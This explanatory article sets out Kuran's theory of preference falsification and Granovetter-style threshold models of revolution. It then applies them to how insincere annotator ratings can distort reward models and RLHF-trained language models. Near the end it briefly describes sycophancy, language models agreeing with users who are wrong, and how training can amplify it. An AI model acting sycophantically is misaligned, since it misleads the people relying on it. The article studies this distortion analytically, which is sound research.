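# Preference Falsification and Pluralistic Ignorance as Distortions in Learned Human Values

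## What preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance are

Preference falsification is the act of misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. Pluralistic ignorance is a group's shared misjudgment of what its own members think. The economist Timur Kuran coined the first term in 1987, and the psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport published the second in 1931. Social scientists have used the two ideas to explain why unpopular rules last and why revolutions surprise people. The ideas also bear on artificial intelligence, since developers train language models on what people write and on which answers people say they prefer. People often write and judge answers knowing that others will see what they say.

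### The fraternity study

Katz's doctoral research at Syracuse University is the textbook case of pluralistic ignorance. On 10 May 1926 the university cancelled classes for two hours, and 4,248 students filled in a questionnaire about college life. *Students' Attitudes*, Katz and Allport's book based on the research, describes how they tried to get frank answers. Students did not sign their names, and they ticked statements so that their handwriting could not identify them. A control group of three hundred answered alone in their rooms, to check whether the presence of others changed the replies.

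In *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), the psychologist Dale Miller gives the version most people in the field now know of a study of white fraternity members. Most members said privately that they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to keep them out. Their other answers on the questionnaire indicated that they did so because they wrongly believed they were in the minority.

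The original study is less clear-cut. In their closing chapter, Katz and Allport report that no more than 5 per cent of students were willing to admit Black students to "intimate social relationships", and that only 7 to 9 per cent would accept Chinese, Japanese, Turkish or Hindu students. Miller's version could still be right, because these figures record whom students would exclude, and the other 95 per cent could include students who had no objection of their own but deferred to their housemates. Students did often attribute exclusion to group opinion and the reputation of the house. But Katz and Allport suspected that this was in part a rationalisation, in which students attributed their own prejudice to the group, and they called their interpretations "still somewhat hypothetical". A tolerant student who yields to an imagined majority and a prejudiced student who uses one as an excuse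 vote the same way and give the same reason. The fraternity study therefore illustrates the problem well but is weak evidence of how common it is.

### The basic terms

In a passage from his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, reproduced on the economics website Econlib, Kuran defines a *private preference* as what a person would express without social pressures and a *public preference* as what they convey to others. *Preference falsification* means choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. *Chameleon voters and public choice* (Kuran, 1987) had already defined private preferences more practically, as the ones people would express in a secret ballot.

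Kuran distinguishes a society's *private opinion*, the sum of its members' private preferences, from its *public opinion*, the sum of their public preferences. Everyday speech uses "public opinion" for both, which hides the gap that interests him. A clear majority can favour a reform in private while an equally clear majority opposes it in public.

Katz and Allport argued in their foreword that what a student confides to a roommate is no more his true opinion than what he tells a professor, since both have a meaning in his behaviour and much of life happens in public. Kuran defines a private preference as what a person would express if no social reward or punishment followed. This definition leaves open whether the private preference is wiser, or more truly the person's own, than the public one.

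A *second-order belief* is a belief about what other people believe or want, such as a fraternity member's belief that his housemates would object. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group hold second-order beliefs about the group that are wrong in the same direction. The name is slightly misleading, because the members are confident in their mistaken beliefs rather than unsure what the group thinks. If only one newcomer misjudges what a dormitory thinks, the term doesn't apply.

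Psychologists also study the *false consensus effect*, the tendency to assume that others are more like oneself than they are. Miller points out that false consensus and pluralistic ignorance are different statistics and can appear in the same data, although they sound like opposites. False consensus is a correlation between people's own positions and their guesses about everyone else's, while pluralistic ignorance is the difference between a group's actual average position and the average position its members attribute to it.

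Suppose ten club members rate a rule from 0 to 10. Five give it 8 and five give it 6, so the average is 7. When asked to guess the average, the first five say 5 and the others say 3. The average guess is 4, three points too low, which is pluralistic ignorance. The members who like the rule more also guess higher, which is false consensus.

Such errors arise in two settings. In a large group nobody can observe everyone, so people judge from the members they happen to see and hear, who may be unusual. Miller reviews studies of prisons in which guards and inmates each thought their own side more hostile to the other than it was. The hardliners on both sides had made themselves the spokesmen. In a small group everyone can see everyone else, and the error comes from watching one another. A student who is lost in a lecture keeps his hand down for fear of asking something stupid. When he sees no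 other hand go up, he concludes that the others are silent because they understand, not because they are embarrassed like him.

### What does not count as falsification

Kuran defines preference falsification fairly narrowly, distinguishing it from the closely related idea of self-censorship. Someone who self-censors withholds information, whereas a falsifier gives misleading information. Kuran told Shankar Vedantam in Hidden Brain's *A Conspiracy of Silence* (2020) that falsification can mean joining the conversation on the side opposite the one you would like to be on. The distinction blurs when an audience treats silence as assent, as when the chair of a meeting asks for objections and nobody speaks.

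Some tactful lies are preference falsification and others are not. When a doctor hides a bad prognosis from a dying patient out of kindness, Kuran does not count it as preference falsification, because the doctor is not disguising a preference. A wedding guest who praises a meal she disliked does fit the definition, even if she means to be kind, because she misstates what she enjoys to avoid the bad social consequences of telling the truth.

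Strategic voting is also not preference falsification. A voter alone in the booth may choose candidate B because her favourite, A, cannot win. Her ballot differs from her first preference, but nobody sees it, so she isn't choosing B to manage anyone's reaction.

*Knowledge falsification* usually accompanies preference falsification. It means misrepresenting what one knows or believes, normally to make a false preference credible. A person who privately dislikes trade quotas but wants to pass for a supporter needs arguments for quotas and has to keep quiet about the evidence against them. Others who hear the arguments may believe them, including people who were under no pressure.

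### Each without the other

The two phenomena occur together so often that writers conflate them. In *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, Ross and Wang (2025) argue that the literature has neglected the distinction, which they base on the kind of expectation involved. Preference falsification depends mainly on beliefs about what others will approve of or punish. Pluralistic ignorance, in its older uses, depends on beliefs about what others actually do, as when a student drinks more than she would like because she overestimates how much her classmates drink. If they are right, the remedies also differ. Accurate statistics about drinking can correct the student's mistake, but they do little for someone who already knows the numbers and keeps up a pretence because she would lose her job if she spoke candidly.

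Kuran's recollection of an economics department where he once worked comes close to a pure case of concealment. The department was under pressure to hire more women, and most members were willing. Many also worried that deciding in advance to hire a woman might mean settling for a weaker candidate. They said so to one another, quite commonly, in private conversation. In the department meeting, he told Hidden Brain, nobody said it. Members who had traded these doubts in the corridor can hardly have thought themselves alone in having them, so ignorance of one another's views does not explain the silence. (Those who only kept quiet were censoring themselves. Anyone who spoke up for the policy against his own judgement went further.)

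A person can also hide a view that really is unpopular. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, an interview with Mounk, Kuran gives the example of a Jew in Spain five hundred years ago who posed as a Christian for fear of the Inquisition. Such a person falsified a religious preference every day but may have judged Christian opinion accurately.

People can also misjudge what others think when nobody is hiding their views. Geiger and colleagues describe an Australian survey, published by Leviston and colleagues in 2013, in which people thought that only a minority of their compatriots believed in climate change, whether natural or human-caused, although a majority or nearly a majority held each view. They also greatly overestimated how many Australians thought the climate was not changing at all. The sceptics overestimated this most, which is false consensus as well as pluralistic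 ignorance. Miller attributes much of the worldwide underestimate of climate concern to media attention to deniers. Lopsided coverage can mislead people even if everyone they meet is candid.

Kuran gives an everyday example that involves both preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance. A group of friends has to decide how to spend an evening, and each thinks the others want to watch a film. In fact, few or none of them do. To seem cooperative, they all say they want to, and they sit through it. Afterward they tell the host they had a good time, so at the next gathering everyone assumes the group loves films. Their false belief about the group led them to misstate their preferences, and those statements then became evidence for the belief. In politics, the same loop can sustain a regime that few people want, until enough of them speak out that others join in.

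### Why choices do not settle the matter

An obvious response is to watch what people do instead of listening to what they say. Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which an observer infers from their choices. The argument for relying on revealed preferences is that people can say they prefer something without having to act on it. If a shopper praises one brand and buys another, the purchase is probably better evidence of which one they prefer.

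Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, objects that the claim "actions reveal preferences" has two meanings, one trivially true and the other false. When a man joins a riot against the government, his action shows that he would rather riot than not, given his situation. It does not show that he wants a change of government. He may have joined because staying out looked dangerous.

People choose an act together with the reactions they expect from others. The rioter chooses between rioting, which keeps him safe among the rioters, and staying home, which means facing them tomorrow. An analyst who reads his choice as a ranking of governments ignores those reactions. How much this matters depends on *observability*, meaning how easily the people whose reactions matter to someone can trace an answer or act to that person. Observability is almost zero for a secret ballot, low for buying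 toothpaste, and high for a show of hands or a signed petition.

Communist Czechoslovakia shows how far people's behavior can differ from their private preferences when they are closely watched. After the playwright Václav Havel and a few friends signed Charter 77, a declaration asking the state to respect certain human rights, the government launched a campaign against them and expected citizens to join. Kuran told Hidden Brain that millions of people, including schoolchildren, wrote to newspapers to condemn the signatories. Some of Havel's friends crossed the street to avoid greeting him, though they admired what he was doing. An observer who applied revealed preference mechanically to these choices would have concluded that the country despised Havel.

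As evidence of a private preference, whether others can trace an act to a person matters more than whether the act consists of words or deeds. Anonymous answers, like those on the Syracuse questionnaire, can be better evidence than a deed done in front of the neighbours. But anonymity removes only the influence of an audience. It doesn't prevent people from shading their answers to protect their self-esteem, as Katz and Allport worried students would.

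### How a language model learns from people

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. In the first and longest stage of training, developers feed it an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the web and from books. At each point in a text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or fragments of words, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the one that actually came next a little more likely. After trillions of such steps, it can plausibly continue almost any kind of document. The model learns from what people chose to write down, and nearly all of that is public preference in Kuran's sense, since the writers meant somebody to read it. An archive of Czechoslovak newspapers from 1977, for example, would contain many denunciations of Havel but hardly any of the admiration people felt for him.

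A program that only continues documents doesn't work well as an assistant, so developers train it further. They usually start by having it imitate good answers written by people or other models. Next, an *annotator*, who may be a paid contractor or an ordinary user, compares two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these judgements to train a second program, the *reward model*, which scores an answer to a given request. They adjust it until the answers annotators preferred tend to score higher than the rejected ones.

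The reward model then scores the language model's answers in place of the annotators, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has many variants. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Some have another AI system do part of the judging from written principles. For mathematics or computer code, developers can often check the answer itself without relying on anyone's opinion.

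An annotator's comparisons may not reveal her preferences, even though they are choices, because her employer can often trace them to her. A contractor who privately likes a blunt answer may mark it down because a supervisor will review the ratings, or because she expects the other annotators to mark it down and does not want to stand out. The reward model receives the same data from her as from a colleague who found the answer rude.

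## Kuran's model of hidden opinions and sudden change

A contractor might rate a blunt answer lower than she thinks it deserves because a supervisor will see the rating, giving up some honesty to protect her standing. Kuran modelled this trade-off in two 1987 articles and later used the model to explain why revolutions surprise people. In politics, one person's silence helps keep others silent, so a small event can sometimes lead large numbers of people to express their hidden opinions within weeks.

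### What a person weighs

In Kuran's theory, someone deciding which preference to express cares about the outcome, their reputation and being truthful. A citizen who wants a new government gains if her support helps bring one about. Other people will reward or punish her for the side she takes. If she says the opposite of what she wants, she feels resentment and her self-respect suffers.

The outcome hardly counts in a large group. One citizen among ten million has almost no effect on who governs, and she will live under the same government whichever side she takes. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, therefore leaves it out of the calculation altogether. (That would be a poor assumption for a committee of five, where one vote can settle the matter.)

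The 1989 model places each private preference, x, on a line from 0, the government's programme, to 1, the opposition's. S is the share of people who publicly side with the opposition, with influential people counting for more: a lieutenant stationed in the capital has a bigger weight than a peasant in a remote region. Each person then compares two payoffs:

- siding with the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
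- siding with the opposition: F(S) + N(x)

The functions f and F give the reputational payoffs. Each rises with the size of the camp, because a camp's members supply many of the rewards, such as camaraderie and a sense of importance. N is the payoff from integrity, which rises as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. For simplicity, Kuran assumes that everyone picks one of the two sides.

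An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a threshold. Suppose the reputational payoff of joining either side is twice that side's share of public support, and the integrity payoff runs from 0, for conveying the opposite of what one wants, to 1, for complete honesty. If S is the opposition's share, a woman who wholeheartedly wants the opposition to win (x = 1) gets 2(1 − S) from siding with the government and 2S + 1 from siding with the opposition. The opposition becomes her better choice once S passes 25 per cent. This is her *threshold*, the share of others who must openly support the opposition before she will. Someone exactly in the middle has a threshold of 50 per cent. A man who wholeheartedly prefers the government has a threshold of 75 per cent, and above it he will publicly side with the opposition despite his private preference.

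If everyone in this society were like the woman, everybody would want a new government but nobody would say so. While no one else opposes the government openly, loyalty is worth 2 to each person and honesty is worth only 1.

The economist Gordon Tullock had earlier proposed a theory of revolution in which people also follow their personal gains and losses but gain nothing from integrity. Under that theory, everyone in the invented society would switch sides at 50 per cent, whatever they privately wanted. Kuran points out that the Shah of Iran's supporters did not all desert him at once in 1978 and 1979, and that some held out at great personal risk even after he fell. Kuran's model allows for such holdouts because the people who liked the Shah best lose the most by pretending to oppose him.

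### How one person can tip a society

In the 1989 model, people differ only in what they privately want. Kuran's later work also lets them differ in how much they need approval and how much they mind pretending, so two people with the same private preference can have different thresholds. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) illustrates the effect of these differences with a society of ten people. The thresholds below are percentages, ordered from the person most willing to oppose the government to the person who never will.

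| Thresholds of persons 1 to 10 | Where open opposition comes to rest |
|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10 per cent |
| 0, **10**, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90 per cent |
| 0, **10**, **30**, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 20 per cent |

In the top row, person 1 opposes the government whatever anyone else does. That makes the opposition 10 per cent of society. Everyone else needs to see at least 20 per cent of society in opposition before joining, so nobody else joins.

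Now suppose a minor event, perhaps a humiliating afternoon in a government office, lowers person 2's threshold from 20 to 10. Person 2 joins the opposition, raising it to 20 per cent. That is enough for person 3 to join, which raises it to 30 per cent and brings in person 4. This continues until only person 10 still supports the government. Such a chain of switches in public preference, in which each switch makes the next one safer, is called a *preference cascade*.

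In the bottom row, person 3 is slightly more cautious and will join only once 30 per cent of people are in opposition. Person 2 still joins after the same afternoon at the office, but the opposition stops growing at 20 per cent. The average threshold is 47 in the top and bottom rows and 46 in the middle one. An observer who knew only people's average willingness to oppose the government would have had no reason to expect a revolution in one society and a single extra dissident in the other.

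Kuran took the arithmetic from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), a sociologist's study of crowds. Granovetter imagines a hundred people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, and the riot spreads until all hundred are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with one rioter. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds differ by only one person.

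The general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the proportion of people who have joined by time t and F[r(t)] is the proportion whose thresholds are no higher than r(t). (This F is not the F in Kuran's payoffs.) If 60 per cent have joined, everyone with a threshold of 60 per cent or less will have joined by the next period. The process reaches equilibrium when r stops changing.

Granovetter deliberately leaves open why people have the thresholds they do, and applies the idea to strikes, migration and walking out of dull lectures as well as riots. The people in his example don't have to be hiding anything. Kuran explains the thresholds by proposing that people conceal a preference to avoid punishment, so nobody can see the thresholds in advance, including the people who would take part.

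In *Sparks and prairie fires* Kuran also proposes a measure of how close a society is to such a cascade, called *revolutionary potential*. In the simplest case, where nobody yet opposes the government openly, it equals the share of people who would end up in the opposition, minus the jump in the opposition's expected support needed to set off the cascade. Two societies can therefore look equally calm but have different scores. If a jump of 50 points would carry the opposition to 80 per cent, the score is 0.3. If a jump of 20 points would carry it to 100 per cent, the score is 0.8.

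Misery alone need not raise this number much. In one of Kuran's cases, 20 per cent of the people come to want the opposition's programme without reservation, and still nobody speaks, because nobody wants to go first. He cites a study by the sociologists David Snyder and Charles Tilly that found no correlation between discontent and collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960. But lighter repression lowers everyone's threshold at once. Kuran thinks this helps explain why the Shah fell after giving the press more freedom, and he quotes Tocqueville's remark that a bad government is in most danger when it starts to reform.

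### Unpopular policies and forgotten objections

Cascades are rare, and most of the time preference falsification keeps things as they are. In one of the 1987 articles Kuran called this *collective conservatism*, meaning that a society keeps a policy it would reject in a secret ballot. Suppose a vocal minority starts to shame anyone who favours a reform. Some reformers protect themselves by praising the existing policy. The reform then looks less popular, which gives the remaining reformers more reason to do the same.

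Kuran thinks elections by secret ballot keep public opinion from straying too far from private opinion. But on a sufficiently sensitive issue, every serious candidate may take the same safe position, which leaves voters no way to reject it. Voters also choose between parties with positions on many subjects, so a party that opposes a reform may win because of its tax policy, and politicians may read the result as a vote against the reform.

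Concealing opinions also leaves people less informed. When many people falsify their knowledge, as the false supporter of trade quotas does, arguments against a policy become hard to find. Nobody can think through every question alone, so people base even their private preferences partly on what they hear others say.

Over generations this can turn a pretended consensus into a real one. Suppose one generation dislikes an institution but praises it in public. Its children hear the praise but not the complaints, so they grow up sincerely supporting the institution unless something in their own lives turns them against it. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* Kuran argues that this is most likely in a closed society with no remaining dissenters, and on subjects that people know mainly from what others tell them. Shoppers can learn from empty shelves that a planned economy is failing, whatever the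 newspapers print, but they have no similar way to learn how a different constitution would work.

Suppose persons 4 to 7 in the ten-person society die and are replaced by four young people who sincerely support the government and would never oppose it. If person 2 has the same bad afternoon, persons 2 and 3 still publicly join the opposition, but the cascade stops there, at 30 per cent. A confidential survey of the four newcomers would find no gap between what they say in public and what they want, even though the consensus they grew up with began in fear.

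### Eastern Europe in 1989

*Sparks and prairie fires*, published in April 1989, examines the French Revolution, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution, all of which surprised even people who had strong reason to anticipate them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, the CIA concluded in a study that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who directed the revolution from exile, promised his followers victory while telling close associates that the Shah would probably survive. As late as December 1978, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

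Seven months after the article came out, the Berlin Wall fell. Poland's government had agreed in April to hold partly free elections, and in June the opposition movement Solidarity won nearly every seat it could contest. In September Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria. In Leipzig, people had begun to march after Monday prayers. About 70,000 marched on 9 October, when many feared the police would shoot, and within a month the crowds had grown to several hundred thousand. After the Wall opened on 9 November, crowds brought down Czechoslovakia's government within weeks, and Havel was the country's president by the end of December. Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, lost control of a rally he had called and was executed four days later.

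Kuran argues in *Now out of Never* that East Europeans had made governments they despised look invincible by hiding their dislike, misleading themselves as much as anyone. In a 1978 essay, Havel had described how this worked, using the example of a greengrocer who puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" among his vegetables. He has no interest in the slogan and only wants to stay out of trouble. But his sign makes the shop next door conspicuous if it has none, so he helps enforce a rule he would gladly see dropped.

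On this account, dissent had become less risky. Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and the Prague Spring in 1968, but Mikhail Gorbachev made it increasingly clear that he would not send them again. Each success then encouraged people in the next country. Kuran and Romero (2019) generalize this in *The Logic of Revolutions*, a review of later research, arguing that one revolution can set off others by changing what people elsewhere expect to gain or lose by protesting.

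In early 1990 the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation, asked a sample of East Germans, on Kuran's behalf, whether a year earlier they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5 per cent said yes, and 76 per cent said it had surprised them completely. People usually overstate what they foresaw, so these answers are quite convincing evidence that the revolution was a surprise.

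It is harder to show that people had privately opposed their governments all along, because after a revolution almost everyone has a reason to claim they did. Kuran warns in a footnote that people who served a fallen regime have a strong incentive to say they did so only to avoid reprisals. This problem weakens some of his own evidence. For example, he reports that many Iranians privately resented having to join the Shah's party in the 1970s, but he relies on accounts written after the Shah had gone.

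Surveys from before 1989 are therefore more useful, and the communist states secretly conducted some. Kuran cites an official Czechoslovak bulletin on public opinion, every issue of which warned researchers not to show it even to friends and acquaintances. He also uses tables from the Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig, which its director, Walter Friedrich, handed out at a conference in February 1991. They show that young East Germans' attachment to socialism fell steeply in the late 1980s. Although these answers predate the outcome, they probably understate the discontent, since a young person answering a state institute might well be careful. But if many young East Germans still believed in socialism in the early 1980s, what happened before 1989 was partly that people changed their minds and partly that they stopped hiding what they thought.

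Hidden opinion doesn't explain everything about that year. Chirot, in *What happened in Eastern Europe*, argues that economic, political and cultural causes were too entangled for any single analysis to cover them all. Timothy Garton Ash, a historian who stood in the crowds in Warsaw, Budapest, Berlin and Prague, wrote in The New York Review of Books about twenty years later that historians had learned a good deal from newly opened government records, but little about why ordinary people had come out onto the streets.

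### Lohmann's explanation of the same marches

The political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied the Leipzig marches and gave a different reason for their growth than Kuran did. Tom Slee (2012) points out in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* that Lohmann and Kuran both started from threshold models and stressed that people under a dictatorship know little about one another. They disagree about how a growing crowd affects the people watching it.

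In Kuran's model, a bigger crowd makes it safer for people to say what they already think. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), Lohmann argues that it also changes what they think. Each citizen has only a partial idea of how bad the regime is, drawn from personal experience. Marching takes effort and carries risk, so when many people march, onlookers conclude that others have had bad experiences too. They learn more from seeing normally cautious people march than from seeing the usual dissidents, who would have marched anyway. If enough cautious people turn out, even citizens who had thought the regime tolerable stop supporting it.

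If someone stayed at home in September and marched in October, Kuran would expect a truly confidential survey in September to have found her already hostile to the regime. Lohmann would allow that she was undecided then and that the October crowds persuaded her. The Leipzig tables cannot settle this, because attachment to socialism was already falling before the marches and could have kept falling because of them.

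The later marches slightly favor Lohmann's account, since they continued into 1991 and attendance rose and fell in waves. A simple threshold model cannot produce waves because, as Granovetter notes, the number taking part never falls unless people can drop out. In Lohmann's account, attendance can fall once marchers have no new information to convey, or when fewer turn out than people expected. Kuran could reply that thresholds move, and that East Germans had less need to march after their free election in March 1990. Both processes could easily have operated in the same crowd.

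### What would refute the theory

It is almost too easy to explain an upheaval as a preference cascade after the fact. People can say that a calm country erupted because its citizens had been hiding their discontent, or that it stayed calm because they were content or nothing set off a cascade. Macy and Evtushenko list studies that have used related threshold models to explain audience booing, crime sprees, failed share offerings and the autism epidemic. Because people can fit this kind of model to so many events, it needs to be tested against predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

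In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran uses hindsight to explain why historians make revolutions look inevitable. Once a revolution has happened, the strikes and grievances that point towards it are easier to recall than the quiet years. Historians also expect a great event to have a great cause, and overlook a ruler's blunder or an accident of timing. In Petrograd in February 1917, for example, food queues, locked-out factory workers, bored off-duty soldiers and a Women's Day march happened to fill the streets on the same day, and four days later the dynasty had fallen.

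In 1989 Kuran still hoped that forecasting would improve. Researchers at the Allensbach Institute were working on ways to detect changes in private preferences, and he thought it might soon be possible to track a society's revolutionary potential. But he also saw that announcing a likely revolution might start one, by telling people how many others were ready to join, or might equally prompt the government to prevent it.

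Kuran (1995) argues in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* that "the ubiquity of preference falsification makes more revolutionary surprises inevitable." He insists that others could refute this claim by constructing a theory that accurately predicts future revolutions, including when they will happen. In the same symposium, the sociologist Randall Collins discussed his earlier forecast that the Soviet empire would break up because it was overextended. Collins was right about the direction but had expected the breakup to take decades, so his forecast does not meet Kuran's standard.

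The reply is fair, but it applies only to the claim that revolutions are unpredictable, which a successful forecaster would refute. Continued failure to forecast them is weak evidence that people are hiding their preferences, because revolutions would also be hard to predict if everyone spoke candidly and crowds were simply volatile, as in Granovetter's square. Kuran wrote about the Arab uprisings in Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, after a Tunisian vegetable seller, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire and protests spread across the region. The uprisings were another surprise, but they do not show which explanation is right.

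The claim about concealment can be tested more directly. If people gave the same answers in public as under real anonymity, on a subject where dissent was dangerous, Kuran would be wrong about that subject. It would also count against his model if a regime's warmest private supporters deserted it as early as everyone else, since in his model they lose the most by pretending to oppose it. History rarely provides such clean comparisons. Duffy and Lafky (2018), in *Living a Lie*, quote Kuran's admission that natural experiments "are seldom precise enough", and they turned to the laboratory, where an experimenter can assign each player a private preference and so know when someone is falsifying it.

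*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) turns Kuran's theory into a computer simulation of many interacting agents and looks for the conditions that make cascades more or less likely. The modellers had to specify several things that a verbal theory can leave vague. Their results show what the model's assumptions imply, but not whether real people resemble its agents.

Even much better surveys of private opinion might not make cascades predictable. In the ten-person society, whether a cascade happened depended on whether person 3 would join at 20 per cent or wait for 30. A survey could record exactly what person 3 wants without revealing this threshold, because even person 3 may not know how they would react to a crowd that does not yet exist.

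## What a model learns from insincere feedback

The people whose writing and judgements train a language model have audiences, as do the citizens in Kuran's model. Their audiences differ between training stages, and standard training does not account for them.

### Who the audience is

The first stage of training uses text that people wrote for others to read. Someone who signs a restaurant review may hear from the owner, and so has more to lose than someone who posts under a pseudonym. Archives also include writing that reveals some of what people once hid, such as Havel's essay on the greengrocer and memoirs published after 1989. A model could therefore learn something about private preferences from public text, and later training may affect whether it expresses those or the preferences people state publicly.

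Next, the model imitates sample answers, often written by contractors who have to satisfy whoever pays them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. OpenAI chose contractors with a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. The company acknowledges that the model reflects its researchers' preferences as well as the contractors', because the researchers also commented on specific examples and talked to the contractors informally.

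The employer usually oversees the comparisons as well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early project in which annotators choosing among four answers agreed with the researchers only 38 or 46 per cent of the time, depending on the task. In a later project with different tasks, researchers gave annotators detailed instructions and regular feedback, and agreement reached 77 per cent. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that some developers keep only the annotators who agree closely with experts. These measures make ratings more consistent, but annotators also learn from them whose opinion counts. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of image labellers, found that workers who had to make sense of the data themselves mainly asked, "what would the client want?"

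An annotator who prefers the safer answer because the instructions say to is not falsifying her preference, since her rating accurately reports how the rule applies. She falsifies it when the task asks for her own view and she gives the one she thinks her employer wants. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert lists as an open question whether annotators follow instructions or their own values. Researchers told the 3,603 annotators in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) to rank answers by their personal preferences and to ignore what the company or others might value. This gave the annotators less reason to guess what the company wanted, but their answers were still linked to their accounts, since the researchers could count how many conversations each annotator had completed.

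*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) notes that developers also train on preferences that language models generate. In some systems, an AI judge applies written principles, whose writers may expect colleagues, customers, regulators and journalists to read them. The judge has no reputation to protect, but it learned to judge from public text and often from earlier human ratings. It can therefore repeat a bias that began as human caution, and keeping its ratings private would not remove that bias. The direction of the bias can vary. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three small open models as annotators for social science and found excessive leniency in some cases, and overcorrection or a retreat to neutral labels in others.

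Even anonymous respondents may slant their answers to protect their self-esteem. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this motive from fear of material consequences and from concern about what others think. Kuran's definition of private preference includes such slanting, because it involves no social reward or punishment.

### From comparisons to scores

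Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and predicts how often people will choose answer A over answer B:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. If A scores 1 point higher than B, it predicts that they will choose A 73 per cent of the time, and if A scores 3 points higher, 95 per cent. Training works backwards from choices to scores, so if annotators choose A in 73 per cent of comparisons, the reward model fits those choices best by scoring A 1 point above B.

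The formula has no place for an audience, but it is easy to add one for illustration. Let d be how much more an annotator privately values A than B, s how much better choosing A would be for her reputation, and λ the observability of her choice. Then:

P(A over B) = σ(d + λs)

Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, analysed models of this general kind, in which people partly want to do what others do. Suppose the annotator's reputation depends on p, the share of other people she believes favour A, so that s = 2p − 1. Then s ranges from −1 if she thinks nobody favours A to 1 if she thinks everyone does, and is 0 if she thinks opinion is evenly divided. Suppose also that annotators privately lean towards B (d = −1) and that λ = 4 when their employer can trace the ratings.

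| Situation | d + λs | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can trace the ratings | −1 | 27 per cent |
| Traceable; annotators believe 75 per cent favour A | 1 | 73 per cent |
| Traceable; annotators know that 27 per cent favour A | −2.84 | 6 per cent |

In the second row, annotators wrongly believe that three quarters of their colleagues favour A, and most annotators choose A. A reward model trained on their choices ranks A above the other answer, although the annotators privately prefer the other one.

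The third row shows the result of telling them the truth. Only about 6 per cent now choose A, so most people who privately prefer A now hide it. The correction ended the pluralistic ignorance but not the pressure to conform, which now favours B. The reward model correctly ranks B above A but makes B's lead nearly three times too large.

Annotators might also learn about their colleagues by watching what they choose. Brock and Durlauf show that when social influence is strong enough, more than one average level of support can sustain itself. Suppose each round of annotators uses the previous round's choices to estimate how many colleagues favour A. If the first round believes that 75 per cent do, the share choosing A runs 73, 70, 65, 54, 34, 9 and then about 1 per cent. If the first round instead believes that 85 per cent do, the share climbs to 90 per cent and stays there, even though the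 annotators' private preferences are the same.

Further training can widen the gap. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a standard method in which the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reward model's score for the answer and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If a language model starts out equally likely to give A or B, and β = 3, A's lead of 1 in the second row makes the model give A 95 per cent of the time. If the reward model had learned the private preference, the language model would give A 5 per cent of the time. The effect is small when the original model almost never gives A.

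Shapira et al. wrote about sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Annotators may sincerely like agreement, so sycophancy does not show that they falsified their preferences. Amplification works the same way whether or not the ratings were sincere.

### What more data can and cannot separate

In the second row of the table, the reward model learns that A leads by 1. A private preference of −1 combined with social pressure of +2 would produce that lead, but so would a private preference of +1 with no pressure. Another million comparisons under the same conditions would measure the lead more precisely but would not show how much of it comes from social pressure.

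*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes a standard guarantee about such data. Given unlimited comparisons between fully visible courses of action, people's choice probabilities determine the value of each course up to a constant, which is enough to find the best one. The guarantee assumes that people choose according to the values the developer wants to learn. If they choose according to d + λs, the model is guaranteed to learn d + λs.

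A person who knows that endorsing a view brings rewards can discount other people's endorsements, but the Bradley–Terry formula includes no such adjustment. *Moral Inversion* (2026) models how a known reward like this changes what later observers can learn from people's actions, even though everyone's private information stays the same.

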